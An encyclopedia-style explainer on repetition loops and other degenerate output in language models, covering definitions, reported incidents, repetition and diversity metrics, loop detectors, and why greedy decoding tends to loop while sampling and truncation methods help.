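# Repetition loops and degenerate output in language model generation

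## How language models write, and how long output goes wrong

Text degeneration is machine-written text becoming repetitive, bland or incoherent. It affects large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and is most noticeable in long output. A user reported one case in a 2026 post titled *"are" you chewing my tokens?* on the support forum of Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools. During a long session, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the word "are" about a thousand times in a row in the notes it produces before answering. Cursor's staff replied that they knew about the problem and had seen it with other models, and they advised stopping the run and starting it again.

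### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, its probability of coming next is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

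where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and $\tau$ is the temperature, a positive number that the user or operator sets. A small $\tau$ stretches the gaps between scores and favors the leading token. A large one shrinks the gaps and gives the others more of a chance. Take a toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 percent. At 0.5 the leader rises to 87 percent, and at 2 it falls to 51. Entropy measures how spread out such a set of probabilities is, and it is near zero when one token is almost certain.

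Some rule then has to pick a token, and engineers call this step decoding. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token. The formula breaks down at a temperature of exactly zero, so by convention "temperature 0" means greedy decoding. At any other temperature the software draws a token at random, with the odds that the formula gives. (Many systems also discard the least probable tokens before the draw.)

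The software appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again on the extended text. It repeats this until the model produces a special end token or the output reaches a preset limit. No step in the procedure checks the text as a whole, and the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out that there is no explicit check for paragraph-level repetition.

The context window is the largest number of tokens that the model can take into account at once. Those tokens include the user's prompt and the model's reply so far, so the model's own words make up a growing share of what it reads as the reply gets longer. When the text no longer fits in the window, the software has to drop or shorten part of it, usually the oldest part. Free-running generation is writing in which the model continues from its own earlier output, with little or no new input.

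A mechanism called attention sets how much each token so far counts toward the model's prediction of the next one. The attention weights sum to one, so when one stretch of text gets more weight, the rest gets less.

Models also differ in their training. A base model has learned only to predict text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Further training turns it into an instruction-tuned model, which follows requests as an assistant. A reasoning model has also learned to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) explain in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* that this lets the model spend extra computation on harder problems. The thousand copies of "are" appeared in a chain of thought.

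### Loops

In a verbatim loop, a model repeats a span of tokens word for word, with nothing in between. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) gives a typical example, in which a text about a burial ground reaches the sentence "The cemetery is designed to be a peaceful place" and then repeats it for the rest of the output.

Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, put the idea formally. A sequence of tokens $w_1, w_2, \dots$ has a cycle of length $n$ if there is a position $T$ such that

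$$w_t = w_{t+n} \quad \text{for all } t \ge T.$$

Before $T$ the text can be anything. From $T$ on, every token equals the one $n$ places later. If "are" is a single token, its loop has $n = 1$; the cemetery loop has an $n$ of about ten. (A cycle of length $n$ is also one of length $2n$, so the natural choice is the smallest.)

To measure how often models loop, Mahaut and Franzon gave three Pythia base models the first 50 characters of ordinary human-written sentences and had them continue for up to 300 tokens with greedy decoding. They counted cycles of more than one token that repeated at least twice. The smallest model, with 70 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), cycled on 98.9 percent of the openings. The two larger ones, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion, did so on about 83 percent. These models are small by current standards and two repeats is a lenient threshold, so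 the figures are weak evidence of how often a chatbot loops in daily use. Still, nothing in the openings called for repetition. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) reports degenerate text in 6.8 percent of the output that several model families wrote from minimal prompts, with repeated phrases that averaged 186 characters.

The formal definition describes a text without an end. If a model sees only a fixed number of the latest tokens, there are finitely many ways to fill that window, and greedy decoding always follows the same window with the same token. So if the output never stopped, it would eventually enter a cycle, though perhaps only after an astronomically long time. A cycle is a practical failure when it comes early and takes up much of the output, so tests on real text need thresholds. The detector in *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026), for example,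 looks for a run of ten tokens that occurs three times, at equal spacing, within a hundred tokens.

In a near-verbatim loop, one word changes with each copy, so the formula no longer applies, although any reader would still see a loop. Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself a "failure"* (2025) quotes one from Google's Gemini: "I am a disgrace to my family. I am a disgrace to my species." Later lines named the planet and the universe.

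In *Right On Q*, Zheng, Xiong and colleagues (2026) give the most careful working definition that covers both kinds. They needed it to sort wrong answers to mathematics problems. They count a response as looping if a unit, anything from a single digit to a paragraph, repeats exactly or with trivial changes, such as a new number or one or two different words. The repetition must contain at least about eight consecutive copies or run for about 1,000 characters. They had Claude Sonnet 5.5 label every wrong answer twice, and on one of their two test sets the labels agreed 93.6 percent of the time. This agreement of one model with itself shows that the definition is clear enough to apply consistently. The researchers settled the disputed and doubtful cases by reading them.

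Researchers differ on whether a model is looping when it redoes the same derivation several times in different words. Zheng and colleagues do not count this as looping, however unproductive it is. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, also separate it from looping and call it excessive reflection, as opposed to effective reflection, which contributes to the solution and then stops. Pipis and colleagues, however, do speak of a model that "loops semantically". In one of their examples, a small reasoning model had to pair letters into two-letter words, with the letters of each word in alphabetical order. It repeatedly derived, with different phrasing, the fact that each word is a sorted pair. Later it collapsed into repeating "the word is the pair sorted" and never recovered. A definition based on wording places the start of the loop at the collapse, but the model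 had stopped making progress well before that.

### Failures without a loop

Text can degenerate without repeating itself if it becomes generic, meaning that it is fluent but would fit almost any prompt. The classic example is the reply "I don't know", which fits nearly every question without helping to answer it. *DharmaOCR* (2026) includes both repetitive and generic sequences in its definition of text degeneration, as is common in the literature.

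Incoherence is the loss of sense from one word or sentence to the next. In August 2026, some users of xAI's chatbot Grok got strings of unrelated words. The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) quotes "people stable stage right professional on steel." Little is known about what happened. TechCrunch journalists could not reproduce the fault, and Gizmodo noted that the public explanation, a "rare temporary generation glitch", came from the Grok account itself.

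Topic drift happens more slowly. Each sentence follows sensibly from the one before, but the text moves away from its subject or task. A history of one bridge might turn into an essay on the steel industry after ten pages. Drift is hard to locate because no single sentence is wrong.

In fixation, the output keeps returning to one subject, phrase or goal whatever the context, though the wording can vary. In May 2025, VentureBeat reported that Grok kept bringing up South African race relations with users of the social network X, including in replies to unrelated questions. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told 404 Media that he suspected someone was adding text on the subject before every prompt. If he was right, the fixation came from outside the model's own writing. The term describes the symptom, whatever its cause. Long conversations between models can show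 something similar, with the same themes recurring.

One output can show several of these failures in turn. PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's "cautiously optimistic"* describes a 2025 log in which Gemini repeatedly failed to fix a programming bug. Its comments turned to self-blame, at first in varied language ("a monument to hubris"), which is fixation. It then listed everything it was a disgrace to, repeating the same sentence almost verbatim, and ended by writing "I am a disgrace" 86 times.

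### Repetition that belongs in the text

A good definition should also exclude legitimate repetition. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) contrasts models with people, who avoid repeating a full sentence because the second copy usually carries no new information. Cases where the second copy does add information are a fair test of the definitions above.

A song's chorus repeats word for word, but it doesn't form a cycle because verses separate the repetitions and the text moves on afterwards. The coda of the Beatles' "Hey Jude" is harder to classify. It repeats one line for about four minutes, far more than eight times, but the repetition is deliberate.

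In a table, the column separators and row labels recur at regular intervals while the contents change. Zheng and colleagues do not count a table or list of cases as a loop if it covers distinct cases and then stops, as when a model tries every value from 2 to 20 and gives an answer. They do call it a loop if the model counts upward without end or keeps testing values long after the answer is settled.

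Program code repeats names and brackets constantly, and sometimes it contains real cycles. If a programmer asks for an array of 256 zeros, the correct output repeats a zero and a comma for hundreds of tokens, but a 257th zero is an error. The first 256 zeros look the same in a correct answer and in an endless loop, so detecting the error requires knowing how many zeros the programmer requested.

A user can also ask for repetition. Ameesha S (2026), in *AI Chatbot 'Emma' Breaks Into Eerie Laughter*, reports that a user told a voice chatbot to say the letter A a hundred times. Repeating the letter would have been correct, but the chatbot became incoherent and produced strange sounds and random words.

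Repetition is a fault only when it serves nothing in the task and continues past the point where the text should have moved on or ended. Applying this criterion takes judgment, so software that looks only at tokens cannot do it fully. In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026) tested a method for stopping loops on prompts likely to cause looping, but also on refrains, repeated labels, tables and requests for exact copying, to see how much legitimate repetition the method would damage.

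### One text, many answers

People also say a chatbot repeats itself when it gives similar answers on separate occasions. For TWiT's *Here's Why AI Sounds So Generic* (2026), the podcast host Mikah Sargent asked GPT-6 in five new chats for a short text canceling dinner with a friend. Three replies contained "I need to cancel dinner tonight", and the other two contained "I won't be able to make dinner tonight". Researchers often call this loss of variety mode collapse.

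Sameness across responses is a separate property from looping within one. The five messages were short and fluent, and none contained a loop. In principle, greedy decoding gives the same answer to the same prompt every time, and that answer may contain no repetition at all. Conversely, a model could loop on a different sentence in each of a hundred runs. Sameness is also sometimes correct. When Sargent asked for the capital of Australia in five more chats, every answer was Canberra.

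### What the failures cost

A loop usually runs until the output reaches its length limit. Zhang and colleagues write that, for a company serving a model to the public, this raises computing costs, lengthens delays and, where capacity is short, threatens the service itself. They add that attackers can cause such loops deliberately.

A model stuck in a loop may also never give its answer. Zheng and colleagues counted how often this happened on 500 competition mathematics problems. The original Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, gave no wrong answers that looped. In heavily compressed versions, retrained with three existing methods to recover lost accuracy, such answers made up between 11.4 and 54 percent of the total.

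An agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself over many steps, can keep failing without anyone noticing. The owner of the Gemini log had stepped away from the computer while the agent worked. After first writing "I am defeated", the agent tried and failed to fix the same bug more than 20 more times. Google's Logan Kilpatrick called the behavior an "annoying infinite looping bug" and said the company was working on it.

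## Measuring repetition and diversity in generated text

Researchers measure repetition to compare two models, or one model before and after a fix. Most of the usual measures count n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive tokens. For example, if each word and period is one token, "I love oranges ." written three times has 12 tokens and 11 bigrams (runs of two), but only 4 distinct bigrams. It has 9 runs of four tokens, of which only 4 are distinct.

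### Counting n-grams

Distinct-$n$ and seq-rep-$n$ turn these counts into scores:

$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{unique } n\text{-grams}}{\text{all } n\text{-grams}} \qquad \text{seq-rep-}n = 1 - \frac{\text{unique } n\text{-grams}}{\text{all } n\text{-grams}}$$

The oranges text has a distinct-2 of 4/11, or 0.36, and a seq-rep-4 of 1 − 4/9, or 0.56. For the same text and $n$, seq-rep-$n$ is 1 minus distinct-$n$. Researchers usually compute distinct-$n$ over a dialogue system's pooled replies, to detect generic ones, and seq-rep-$n$ within a single text, to detect loops.

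Paraphrasing the sentences gives "I love oranges . Oranges delight me . I adore them .", which also has 12 tokens but repeats no bigram or four-token run. Distinct-2 rises to 1 and seq-rep-4 falls to 0. Both are perfect scores, although the text still makes one point three times. A string of random words would score just as well. Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao (2020) note in *Evaluation of Text Generation* that researchers rarely use diversity measures alone, because greater diversity can reduce quality.

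Length distorts both scores. The longer a text gets, the more often its next word is one that it has already used. Psychologists met this problem decades ago when they used the same ratio to study children's speech, as Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022) recount in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*. Their remedy is to divide the number of distinct tokens, $N$, by the number that chance would produce. If a text of $C$ tokens draws each one at random from a vocabulary of $V$ equally likely words, a given word fails to appear with probability $((V-1)/V)^C$. The adjusted score is therefore

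$$\text{EAD} = \frac{N}{V\left[1 - \left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^C\right]}.$$

With a vocabulary of 100 words, ten random draws give about 9.6 distinct words and a thousand draws give all 100. Distinct-1 falls from 0.96 to 0.10, even though the same process produced the words. The adjusted score is about 1 in both cases.

Real language doesn't use all words equally often, so the correction is only approximate. Liu and colleagues tested it on ten dialogue systems and two datasets. The rank correlation with crowdworkers' diversity ratings rose from 0.42 to 0.62 on one dataset and from 0.62 to 0.65 on the other. Ten systems is a small sample, though, and the researchers had excluded workers whose ratings were too far from the average. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the adjusted score as length-independent, which is an overstatement because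 the score still fell with length on Twitter data.

### Compression

Compression programs such as gzip replace a repeated string with a short pointer to its earlier copy, so repetitive text shrinks more. The compression ratio uses this to measure repeats of any length:

$$\text{CR} = \frac{\text{size of the original text}}{\text{size of the compressed text}}$$

A higher compression ratio (original size divided by compressed size) means more repetition. Some papers, including *SPA* (2026), which presents a method for teaching models new facts, divide compressed size by original size instead, so the direction needs checking before comparing figures. Like n-gram scores, the ratio does not detect paraphrase. Gzip also finds matches only within the previous 32 kilobytes, so it misses copies that are further apart.

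Shaib and colleagues (2024), in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, compared diversity scores on news summaries by six models. The compression ratio correlated with most of the n-gram scores and was much faster to compute than the pairwise scores. They recommend reporting it with three other measures: the compression ratio of part-of-speech sequences (which catches repeated sentence patterns), a count of four-token runs that recur across texts, and self-BLEU, described below.

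They also insist on reporting length. The human-written news articles in their data averaged 452 words and had a ratio of 2.62, while GPT-4's 55-word summaries had a ratio of 2.36, so the articles looked more repetitive. When the researchers cut all texts to the length of the shortest, GPT-4's summaries had the slightly higher ratio, at 2.29 compared with 2.27 for the articles. Cutting texts this way is poorly suited to studying loops, however, because it removes the end of the text, where a loop is most likely to be.

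### Comparing texts with one another

Self-BLEU measures sameness across responses, such as the near-identical messages canceling dinner. BLEU, a score from machine translation, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far a text's n-grams also occur in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU treats all the other outputs as the references and takes the average. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) writes it, for a set $S$ of outputs, as

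$$\text{self-BLEU}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\text{BLEU}(s,\, S \setminus \{s\}).$$

A low value means high diversity, but the value stays low even if every output loops, as long as each loops on a different sentence. The measure is also slow because it compares every text with every other. Shaib and colleagues estimated that pairwise scores like this one would take 48 to 800 hours to compute for about 50,000 short instructions.

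Embeddings offer a way to catch paraphrase. A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For $m$ texts with embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_m$, a common diversity score is one minus the average similarity of all pairs:

$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i, e_j)$$

It should correctly come out low for the three paraphrases about oranges when applied sentence by sentence. The weakness is that texts can be similar without being redundant. As He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, language models can be insensitive to negation and word order, so "I love oranges" and "I don't love oranges" may count as near-copies. Scores of this kind can also vary too little between sources to be useful. When Shaib and colleagues tried BERTScore,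 which matches texts through embeddings of their tokens, every source in their news data, human or machine, had an average similarity between 0.67 and 0.70.

### Comparing texts with human writing

Human writing also repeats itself, so another approach is to measure how far generated text departs from human writing. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of 5,000 web documents for up to 200 tokens. They counted a text as looping if it ended with a phrase repeated at least three times. In the table, beam search means tracking several candidate texts and returning the most probable, and plain sampling means sampling at temperature 1.

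| Text | Perplexity | Self-BLEU | Zipf coefficient | Ends in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 73.66% |
| Beam search | 1.48 | 0.44 | 0.94 | 28.94% |
| 40 most probable tokens, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 8.86% |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.28 | 0.93 | 0.22% |

Self-BLEU is the same for beam search and for the low-temperature method below it, although beam search looped three times as often.

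The Zipf coefficient describes how steeply word frequency falls from the commonest word to the rarest. If $f(r)$ is the frequency of the word with rank $r$, then roughly

$$f(r) \propto \frac{1}{r^{s}}$$

and $s$ is the coefficient. Its purpose is to show whether a model overuses common words. Since it depends only on word counts, shuffling all the words of a text leaves it unchanged. Beam search comes within 0.01 of the human value while more than a quarter of its texts end in a loop.

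Perplexity measures how predictable a text of $N$ tokens is to a language model:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 12 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. The looping texts have the lowest perplexities in the table, so a lower value does not always mean better text. Holtzman and colleagues therefore argue that good output should have a perplexity close to that of human text.

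Nonsense can also match the perplexity of human text. In *MAUVE*, Pillutla, Swayamdipta et al. (2021) generated texts whose first 15 percent was random tokens, then chose the rest to bring the running perplexity to the human level. The result came within 0.05 of the human figure, closer than any serious method they tried. He et al. got a similar result by stringing together common four-token phrases at random. Drawing from the ten most common phrases gave a perplexity of 4.5, and drawing from the top hundred gave 18.2, compared with 25.6 for real paragraphs. A somewhat larger pool would probably have matched the real text. They also found that GPT-2 models tend to assign lower perplexity to text from their own version. For example, the small model gave a lower perplexity to its own output than to the large model's.

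MAUVE, the measure that Pillutla and colleagues proposed, compares two whole collections of texts. A language model turns each text into an embedding, and a clustering program sorts the embeddings into 500 groups. The human collection then becomes a distribution $P$ over the groups, and the machine collection a distribution $Q$. The next step is to mix them, $R_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda)Q$, and to measure how far each lies from the mixture with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

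$$\text{KL}(P\,|\,R) = \sum_j P(j)\log\frac{P(j)}{R(j)}.$$

As $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1, the points

$$\left(e^{-c\,\text{KL}(Q|R_\lambda)},\; e^{-c\,\text{KL}(P|R_\lambda)}\right)$$

trace a curve, where $c$ is a scaling constant (5 by default). MAUVE is the area under it and equals 1 when the distributions match. The first coordinate drops when the machine writes things that people don't, such as loops. The second drops when the machine fails to write things that people do. In the researchers' tests, greedy decoding scored 0.02 and plain sampling 0.88.

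MAUVE needs large collections of text (its paper used 5,000 samples per setting), so it cannot score a single output. It can also miss errors early in a text. When Tianxing He and colleagues replaced ten tokens in each of 1,000 paragraphs with random ones, the score fell by 99 percent if the tokens were at the end of the paragraph, but by only 1 percent if they were at the start. The standard version uses GPT-2's embedding of the last token, which mostly reflects the text just before it, so a loop that the model escaped early on might barely change the score. With RoBERTa embeddings, MAUVE detected the errors in every position but not sentences in the wrong order.

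Pillutla and colleagues tested how well these measures agree with readers by asking crowdworkers which of two continuations seemed more human, for eight combinations of GPT-2 size and sampling method. The workers' ranking correlated at 0.95 with MAUVE, 0.83 with the Zipf coefficient, 0.81 with perplexity, 0.74 with distinct-4, 0.60 with self-BLEU and −0.17 with a simple repetition score. The workers had little repetition to react to, because all eight combinations used sampling methods that, in the data of Holtzman and colleagues, loop about as rarely as people do. The result for the repetition score is therefore not evidence that readers don't mind repetition. Diversity itself is even harder to judge, because people tend to confuse it with quality, as Shaib and colleagues note.

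### Detecting loops

A loop detector decides whether each output contains a loop, and the loop rate is the share of outputs that do. That rate depends on the detector's rule. The company Liquid AI, in *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (2026), looks for a section that repeats at least four times over at least 60 characters. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, look for a unit of 5 to 40 tokens that repeats at least three times at the end of the output. Pipis and colleagues require a run of 30 tokens that occurs at least 20 times anywhere in the response. The table shows how many consecutive copies of "I love oranges ." would trigger each of these rules and three rules from earlier.

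| Rule | Copies needed |
|---|---|
| Holtzman and colleagues: a phrase three times at the end | 3 |
| Liquid AI: a section four times, over 60 characters | 4 |
| *Rewriting or Reweighting?*: ten tokens three times, equally spaced | 5 |
| Lazaridis and colleagues: 5 to 40 tokens three times at the end | 6 |
| Zheng and colleagues: about eight consecutive copies | 8 |
| Pipis and colleagues: 30 tokens 20 times | 27 |

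The sentence is too short for the fourth rule, but two copies make a unit of eight tokens. The last rule becomes very strict for long units. If a model repeated a passage of 2,000 tokens, the twentieth copy would begin after 38,000 tokens. Pipis and colleagues stopped their reasoning models at about 30,000 tokens, so the rule could never count such a loop.

They also measured how much the threshold matters, using greedy decoding on competition mathematics problems. Under their own rule, the small model OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 percent of responses and its teacher, QwQ-32B, in 4 percent. When a ten-token sequence occurring ten times was enough to count as a loop, the rates rose to 84 and 49 percent. Nearly all the extra cases they inspected were false alarms, such as a formula the model had good reason to repeat. OpenThinker3-1.5B had a lower loop rate than a 32-billion-parameter Qwen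 model under the strict rule (30 against 37 percent) but a higher one under the looser rule (84 against 64 percent). Small changes around the strict rule made little difference. Loop rates from different papers are therefore comparable only if the rules are similar.

Exact matching can miss near-verbatim loops. When asked to list the 88 constellations, a small version of Google's Gemma 4 gave "Volans" for every entry after number 47. Lazaridis and colleagues therefore added a second rule that strips list markers and looks for four identical lines in a row. They then had people label 81 outputs without seeing the detector's results. The detector found about 82 percent of the loops, and about 88 percent of the outputs it flagged were real loops. Few other detectors come with such a check.

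### Detecting loops while the model writes

Software meant to interrupt a loop must detect it early. *LoopGuard* (2026) checks for two signs: fewer than 20 percent unique tokens and a compressed size below 12 percent of the original. It acts only if the repetition persists, so a brief refrain doesn't trigger it.

Other detectors use the model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes at each token. In the best-known example, *Word Salad Chopper*, Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025) split chains of thought at blank lines and labeled a chunk "word salad" if its embedding was at least 0.99 similar to that of an earlier chunk. This catches near-copies that exact matching misses, but comparing every chunk with all earlier ones is too slow to do during generation. So they used the labels from 1,000 chains of thought per model to train a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the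 numbers in the hidden state at the end of each chunk.

For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model at temperature 0, the classifier was right on 90 to 94 percent of chunks, depending on the test set. At temperature 0.6, it was right on 88 to 94 percent on three of the four sets, but only 78 percent on problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). These figures measure agreement with automatic labels, and the training labels are crude. Once several near-copies have appeared in a row, every later chunk is labeled word salad. This rule suits graduate-level science questions at temperature 0, where 96 percent of the later chunks were near-copies, but not the AIME problems at temperature 0.6, where only 14 percent were. The classifier's accuracy shows only that the hidden state carries information about the repetition, which does not establish the researchers' claim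 that the model is "self-aware" when trapped.

Their system cuts the output after two flagged chunks in a row and prompts the model to finish. On the science questions at temperature 0, this shortened the output by 54 percent and lowered accuracy from 45.0 to 42.4 percent. At temperature 0.6, it shortened the output by 14 percent without lowering accuracy. Some outputs fell back into a loop after the cut.

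Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, try to detect loops before the repetition starts. For the model Phi-4-reasoning, they report an early-detection rate of 74 percent and a false-positive rate of 28 percent. They call the false-positive rate low, but whether it is low enough depends on how common loops are. If 50 of 1,000 responses loop and both rates apply per response, the detector would catch 37 loops and raise 266 false alarms.

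## Why the most probable text is dull, and how sampling helps

The decoding rule alone can determine whether a model loops. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, nearly three quarters of GPT-2's texts ended in a loop with greedy decoding, and almost none did with plain sampling. Much later research on text degeneration starts from this contrast.

The paper's best-known example gives the model a news item to continue, about scientists who find English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Beam search with 32 candidate texts started a sensible sentence about a published study, then repeated "Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México" until the end. With 64 or more candidates, it ended the text immediately. Plain sampling avoided the loop but turned the unicorns into cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros" whose only words were "Lunch, marge."

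Repetition loops are the more puzzling failure because one might expect a language model's most probable text to be its best, given that training raises the probability of text that people wrote.

### Likely and typical

The usual explanation rests on three premises:

1. The model's probabilities approximate those of human writing.
2. Greedy decoding and beam search look for the most probable text.
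3. The most probable text is unlike what people typically write.

If all three are true, the search fails because it succeeds: it finds what it is looking for, and that isn't human-like text.

The third premise sounds like a contradiction, but a biased coin shows how it can hold. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Typical Sampling*, use one that lands heads 60 percent of the time. The likeliest single result of 100 tosses is 100 heads. Compared with any one particular run of 60 heads and 40 tails, it is likelier by a factor of

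$$\frac{0.6^{100}}{0.6^{60}\times 0.4^{40}} = 1.5^{40} \approx 11\text{ million}.$$

Even so, 100 heads would come up about once in 15 billion trillion attempts. Roughly $1.4 \times 10^{28}$ different sequences have exactly 60 heads, and together they make up 8 percent of attempts. About 97 percent of attempts have between 50 and 70 heads.

Information theory makes this precise. The information content, or surprise, of an outcome with probability $p$ is $-\log_2 p$ bits, and the entropy $H$ is the average surprise. A run $y$ of $T$ tosses is typical if its surprise per toss is close to the entropy:

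$$\left|-\frac{1}{T}\log_2 p(y) - H\right| < \varepsilon$$

for some small $\varepsilon$. The coin has an entropy of 0.97 bits per toss, while 100 heads carries only 0.74. The longer the run, the closer the typical runs come to having all of the probability between them.

Greedy decoding applied to this coin would choose heads every time, because heads is always the best guess, and the result would be a loop. Coin flips are independent, but in text each choice changes the probabilities that follow, and a phrase usually becomes more probable each time it repeats. The coin example therefore explains why the most probable text is unusual, but not why a model gets stuck on a particular phrase.

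Holtzman and colleagues found that beam search already produces text far more probable than human text, as measured by perplexity. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that better text has a higher probability and the search fails to find it. They suggest that people avoid stating the obvious, as the philosopher Paul Grice observed of conversation, and so keep choosing words to which a model assigns lower probability. They offered this as a conjecture and did not test it. If it is right, training larger models to predict one word at a time is unlikely to solve the problem.

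### Evidence from machine translation

There are usually too many candidate texts to find the one a model considers most probable. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a way to do it for translation. Each added token lowers a translation's probability, so a program can drop any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one so far and still be certain of finding the most probable translation.

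They ran this exact search on 2,169 English sentences to be translated into German. For 51.8 percent of them, the most probable translation was empty. Exact search had a BLEU score of 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 30.3 for beam search with ten candidates. Beam search did well even though it missed the most probable translation for 57.7 percent of the sentences. Greedy decoding missed it for 73.6 percent, so the second premise is only roughly true of either method. With a larger and better model, the empty translation was still the most probable for 25.8 percent of the sentences.

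For example, if a good translation has 20 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 70 percent, the whole translation has a probability of 0.08 percent. An empty translation is more probable if the model gives the end token a probability of 0.1 percent at the start.

Stahlberg and Byrne traced the problem to the model's bias toward short output. When they ruled out the shortest translations, the search often chose ones that were only slightly longer. But when they fixed the length to that of the human translation, exact search scored 37.9 on a subset of the sentences and beam search 37.0. The most probable translation of the right length was therefore a good one, which limits the third premise. A source sentence determines most of what its translation must say, whereas the opening of a story leaves almost everything open.

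Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, attribute the problem to the search for the most probable translation. They drew 1,000 plain samples per sentence from translation models for three language pairs, in both directions. The samples matched human translations fairly well in length, word frequency and word order, while beam search usually matched them less well and produced shorter text. An empty translation turned up for at most a third of the sentences in any test set, and where it did, it appeared about once in the 1,000 samples. Probability can be spread so thinly that even the most probable translation has only a tiny share of the total. For 37 percent of one set of English sentences, all 1,000 sampled German translations were different.

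Both explanations are partly right. A competent translator almost never returns an empty translation, so a model that does so even once in several thousand attempts has learned something wrong. Searching for the most probable output then turns this rare error into a common one. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) takes a similar position. It accepts that the whole distribution matters, but examines what causes bad output to become the most probable.

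Eikema and Aziz found that a single sample gave worse English-to-German news translations than beam search, scoring 20.5 to beam search's 34.9 on METEOR, a measure of similarity to human translations. Drawing 30 samples and choosing the one most similar to the rest, a method called minimum Bayes risk decoding, raised the score to 31.5. For Nepali and Sinhala, the two languages with little training data, this method beat beam search on average, by 26.0 to 24.3.

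### Choosing typical words

If good text is typical rather than maximally probable, a decoder could aim for typicality directly. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) proposes that text seems human when its total information is close to the average for the language. Meister and colleagues apply this idea to each word, hypothesizing that people choose words whose surprise is close to the entropy at that point, because very predictable words waste effort and very surprising ones risk misunderstanding. *The Stable Entropy Hypothesis and Entropy-Aware Decoding* (2023) also proposes that entropy should be neither too high nor too low, but tracks it over the course of a text.

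Meister and colleagues used models trained for three tasks to measure human text, and found that the difference between surprise and entropy clustered around zero. The narrow spread of these differences is better evidence about how people write than their average, which would be zero for any model whose probabilities are accurate.

Their method, locally typical sampling, ranks tokens by how close their surprise is to the entropy and keeps the closest ones until their total probability reaches a set level. If the entropy is 2 bits, a token with a probability of 25 percent ranks ahead of one with 60 percent, because the first has a surprise of exactly 2 bits. The method can therefore discard the most probable token.

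The practical gain was small. At the method's best setting, crowdworkers rated its stories 4.15 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.13 for top-p sampling (described below) and 4.12 for stories by people, with a standard error of 0.02. The method's repetition score was 0.30, the same as for the better top-p setting and close to the human 0.28. Its more convincing advantage is that repetition stayed near the human level at most settings, so users have less to tune. For news summaries, where the article largely determines the content, beam search had the highest rating.

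### Why endless greedy output must cycle

Whatever the model, greedy decoding with a fixed window must also eventually cycle if the output never ends, because the same window always leads to the same next token and the number of possible windows is finite. A window of $W$ tokens from a vocabulary of $V$ can be filled in $V^W$ ways. With a vocabulary of three tokens and a window of two, there are nine possible windows, so one must repeat within the first ten. Sampling need not cycle, because the same window can lead to different tokens.

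The proof does not show when the cycle starts. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a window of 1,024, which allows about $10^{4814}$ different windows. The texts in the study by Holtzman and colleagues had at most 40 tokens of opening and 200 of continuation, so they never filled the window. Until the window is full, the text the model reads grows at each step, so no earlier state can return. Nearly three quarters of the greedy texts still looped. Those loops need another explanation, in which the model gives the same continuation to contexts that are similar but not identical.

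### Cutting off the tail

Plain sampling rarely loops, but it sometimes draws tokens that make no sense in context. At a given point, a vocabulary contains tens of thousands of these tokens, which Holtzman and colleagues call the "unreliable tail". Each has a tiny probability, but their probabilities add up. If the chance of drawing one is 1 percent per step, a 200-token text has an 87 percent chance of containing at least one. The model then has to continue from it, which makes further mistakes more likely.

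Truncation sampling removes the tail before the draw and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. The three common methods differ in where they cut:

- Top-k keeps the $k$ most probable tokens.
- Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability is at least $p$. Holtzman and colleagues introduced it.
- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's.

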